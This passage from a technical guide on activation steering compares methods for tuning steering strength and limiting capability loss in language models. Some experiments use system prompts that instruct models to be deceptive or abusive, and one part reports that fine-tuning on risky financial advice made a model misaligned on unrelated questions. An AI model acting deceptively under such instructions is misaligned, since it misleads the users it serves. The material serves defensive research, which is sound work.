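| 2 | 58% | 91 | 1.3 | 9% | 84 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 81% | 86 | 4.9 | 22% | 58 | 15 |
| 8 | 35% | 22 | 31 | 3% | 15 | 38 |

The text has collapsed at 8 for both behaviors, so there is no need to run 16. Formal tone has a usable range that starts between 0.5 and 1 and ends between 2 and 4, where the accuracy loss exceeds the limit. The best tested coefficient is 2. If the loss keeps growing with the square of the coefficient, it would be about 2.0 points at 2.5 and 2.9 at 3, so 2.5 is worth testing but 3 would leave no margin. The experimenter then settles on a coefficient and confirms it on new questions.

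The closing question has no usable range of coefficients. It exceeds the accuracy limit at a coefficient of 2 and reaches its onset only at 4, where the text is already poor. But the behavior does respond to steering, so the vector points at least partly in the right direction, and a less damaging method might have a usable range. If the rate of closing questions had stayed near 5% at every coefficient, reducing the damage would not help, and the next step would be to examine the vector or the layer.

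### Moving activations only as far as a target

Uniform addition pushes every token by the same amount, including tokens that already show the behavior. Herbster and colleagues compared it with two methods that check each token first. They train a classifier on examples with and without the behavior, which gives a direction and a boundary between the two groups. A token's projection onto that direction determines which side of the boundary it is on.

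Both methods leave a token unchanged if it is already on the desired side. Otherwise, Steer-to-Target-Projection moves it to a fixed point among the positive examples. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection moves it across the boundary in proportion to its distance from it:

shift = 2α · (boundary − projection)

With α = 1, the token moves to the other side of the boundary, at the same distance from it as before. The table gives the shifts for three hypothetical tokens, with the boundary at 0 and the target at 5.

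| Projection before steering | Uniform addition | To target | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| −0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the experiments, system prompts told Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B to be deceptive, dismissive or abusive, and steering was used to restore the opposite trait. A judge model scored trait and coherence from 0 to 100. Without steering, the trait scores under these prompts were between 20 and 31. Each cell below gives the trait score, then the coherence score.

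| Model and trait | Uniform addition | To target | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 75, 89 | 77, 87 | 62, 89 |
| Llama, compassion | 78, 87 | 75, 91 | 71, 95 |
| Llama, non-toxicity | 85, 91 | 83, 94 | 79, 91 |
| Qwen, honesty | 80, 93 | 66, 92 | 54, 93 |
| Qwen, compassion | 71, 95 | 77, 95 | 78, 95 |
| Qwen, non-toxicity | 86, 92 | 92, 94 | 93, 95 |

Coherence averages about 91 for uniform addition, 92 for steering to a target and 93 for mirroring. These averages are close partly because Herbster and colleagues chose settings that kept most of the unsteered model's coherence. The largest difference is for compassion in Llama, 87 versus 95.

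Capability differs much more. Unsteered, Llama scored 82.2% on MMLU. These are the losses in percentage points at the chosen settings:

| Trait | Uniform addition | To target | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 13 | 16 | 3 |
| Compassion | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The 16-point loss occurs because ordinary text in Llama, such as exam questions, falls on the dishonest side of the boundary or close to it, so steering to a target moves harmless tokens a long way. Mirroring moves tokens near the boundary only slightly. In Qwen, the loss from steering to a target was at most about 2.5 points for either trait. It is worth checking where neutral text falls relative to the boundary before using this method on a new model.

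The honesty comparison makes mirroring look better than it is, because mirroring also steered less. Its honesty score in Llama was 62, against 75 for uniform addition, and a weaker uniform coefficient would also have done less damage. However, both new methods used the strongest setting in their range for honesty in both models, so a wider search might have raised their scores.

The toxicity results are the best evidence that steering to a target and mirroring have a wider usable range than uniform addition. Herbster and colleagues compared steered replies to ordinary requests with the unsteered model's replies, so a win rate of 50% means steering did not make the replies worse. Uniform addition won 37% at a coefficient of 1 and only 6% at 3, the coefficient chosen to restore non-toxicity. Steering to a target won 44 to 51% across its whole range, and mirroring won 49 to 53%. The trait scores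 came from layer 26 and the win rates from layer 29, so the settings do not match exactly, but a gap of three layers is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The same study found that uniform addition lost much of its effect after small changes in layer or coefficient, while the other two methods worked over a wider range. In ten-turn conversations about an emotional problem, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% under uniform addition and stayed stable only with mirroring. The extra computation is negligible, since all three methods and the unsteered model took about 61 milliseconds per token.

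### Steering fewer positions

Another way to limit the damage is to stop steering early. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, start steering at the last token of the prompt and stop after one to five tokens. This can work for refusals, for example, because once steering has made the model begin with "Sorry", it continues the refusal without further steering.

The experiments used Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness, giving the final answer to a math problem in a box, and giving it as plain text. Steering briefly often kept much of the effect of steering every token and preserved more accuracy. It worked even for the format of the final answer, which the model writes long after the steering has ended. Steering five tokens generally had a stronger effect than steering one, but lowered accuracy somewhat.

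The comparison is weaker evidence for the exact width of the window. For ordinary vector addition, Zhu and Zhu tried only strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. In their test of different durations, they accepted any setting that kept at least 80% of the unsteered accuracy, so a setting that lowered accuracy from 60% to 48% would qualify.

A coefficient tuned for every token is usually too weak for one token. If A is the total attention that later tokens pay to all the steered positions and a is the attention they pay to the one position that remains, Zhu and Zhu's estimate of the matching coefficient is

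α_one = α_all · A / a

With hypothetical values of α_all = 0.1, A = 0.6 and a = 0.05, the coefficient rises to 1.2. In OLMo 3 7B, the coefficient estimated this way matched the effect on attention better than the other strengths tested. It may still not be the best setting, because reproducing the effect of full steering can also reproduce its damage.

Brief steering may work poorly for some problems. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the generated tokens, not the prompt, Llama's honesty score under uniform addition fell from 75 to 38. They suspect steering the prompt tokens weakens the hostile instruction before the model starts to write. If so, steering only the last prompt token would leave most of that instruction intact.

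### Steering fewer dimensions

A steering vector usually changes thousands of activation entries, some of which may have nothing to do with the behavior. AUSteer, the method in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), changes at most 100. It works on the inputs to the weight matrices in attention heads or feed-forward blocks, the two main parts of each layer.

For each entry, AUSteer counts how often its value is higher in the good example of a contrasting pair than in the bad one. An entry that is higher in 95% of pairs, or lower in 95%, ranks above one that is higher in 60%. It then multiplies each selected entry x instead of adding a fixed amount:

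x ← x · (1 + γ)

The size of γ is a global strength times the share of pairs that agree. Its sign is positive for entries that are usually higher in the good example and negative for the others. Because the change is proportional to x, it adapts to each input and to the scale of the model's activations, so the strength doesn't need to be converted for their length.

Changing a single entry in an attention head's output can help or hurt, depending on the entry. Feng and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B Chat on a set of yes-or-no questions. The unsteered model answered 70.5% correctly, and the better of two methods that steer a whole head reached 73.7%. Changing one of that head's 128 entries reached 74.5%, while changing some others made the model worse. They tried 32 entries, so the best result is probably due in part to luck.

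The main comparison covers five benchmarks of commonsense reasoning and math. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Unsteered | CAA | AUSteer, attention | AUSteer, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 56.0% | 58.5% | 59.6% | 61.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.2% | 81.1% | 82.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.6% | 80.6% | 83.2% | 81.5% |

AUSteer also reduced toxic output more than CAA in all three models, though the difference was less than a point in Gemma. In Gemma, replacing the proportional change with a fixed one lowered the average accuracy by 1.9 points, and choosing the entries at random lowered it by 4.9.

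These results show that a small change can be more effective, but not that it widens the usable range of coefficients for a trait such as sycophancy. In the reasoning and math tests, the steering aims to raise accuracy, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show whether unrelated abilities were damaged. Testing whether the range widens would require steering a trait to the same score with both methods and comparing the losses in other abilities.

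### Choosing strength for each prompt

In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory, token probabilities peak at a different coefficient for each context, which is a reason to vary the coefficient. *RAPTOR* (2026) calculates the coefficient for each prompt and layer, using a classifier that estimates the probability that the concept is present. It adds just enough of the vector to bring that probability to 99.99%, or to 0.01% when steering away from the concept.

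Depending on the task, 54 to 83% of the combinations of prompt and layer needed steering, and the rest had already reached the target. The median strength was between 3.6 and 12.4, but the largest was 249. A fixed coefficient near the median would therefore disturb many prompts for no benefit and be far too weak for a few. Prompts that need very large strengths are a problem for this method too, since reaching a classifier's target does not guarantee readable text. Capping the strength at a value from the first step of the two-step search would be a sensible precaution. Prompts that reach the cap probably need another method.

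*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* weakens steering when the activation already points toward the desired behavior, and reduces it to zero when the prompt is too unlike the examples that produced the vector. This should prevent some damage on unrelated requests, but it also leaves relevant prompts unsteered if the examples don't cover them.

*Steer Like the LLM* sets a separate coefficient for each token. It treats a prompt as a form of steering that affects some tokens more than others, and trains the coefficients to reproduce the changes that a prompt causes in the activations. The method requires a prompt that already produces the behavior, so it helps most where prompting works but steering with a fixed coefficient does not.

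### When to stop steering

Testing a prompt before running a large sweep is worthwhile because it sets the score that steering has to beat. For targets that need exact words or particular facts, prompting will usually win. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, prompting beat steering on public figures by so much that a finer choice of coefficient is unlikely to close the gap.

For other behaviors, the choice between prompting and steering can depend on what the model already tends to do. In Zhu and Zhu's tests, prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on refusing harmful requests and on plain-text answers. They suspect that the models tend to put math answers in boxes, so an instruction to use plain text has to overcome that tendency. If a model repeatedly fails to follow a clear instruction, steering is worth trying even when prompting works for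 similar behaviors.

It is reasonable to give up on steering if the vector is stable, several layers and both signs have been tried, and there is still no usable range of coefficients with one of the less damaging methods. A coefficient that fails on new questions is a weaker reason to stop, but Raj does not choose another one after such a failure, because that would turn the test questions into tuning data. Trying again requires fresh questions.

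The choice between steering and prompting sometimes depends on access. Steering requires access to the model's internal activations, so it can't be used on a model available only through a company's interface. Prompting is a weak defense when an attacker controls the prompt, which is the case Herbster and colleagues designed their methods for.

There is little evidence to guide the choice between steering and fine-tuning. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out that most studies compare steering methods with one another or with prompts, and few include fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning improved honesty more than steering did. They attribute much of that result to poor training examples and layer choice for the steering vectors, since their own vectors reduced dishonest answers on one benchmark by 60%, compared with 15% in the earlier work.

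They also report a case where steering did not go far enough. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, 40.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Steering toward honesty lowered the rate to 24.2% with the target method and 20.8% with mirroring. When a fault comes from training and must be almost completely removed, further training is more promising, with steering as a stopgap until it is done.
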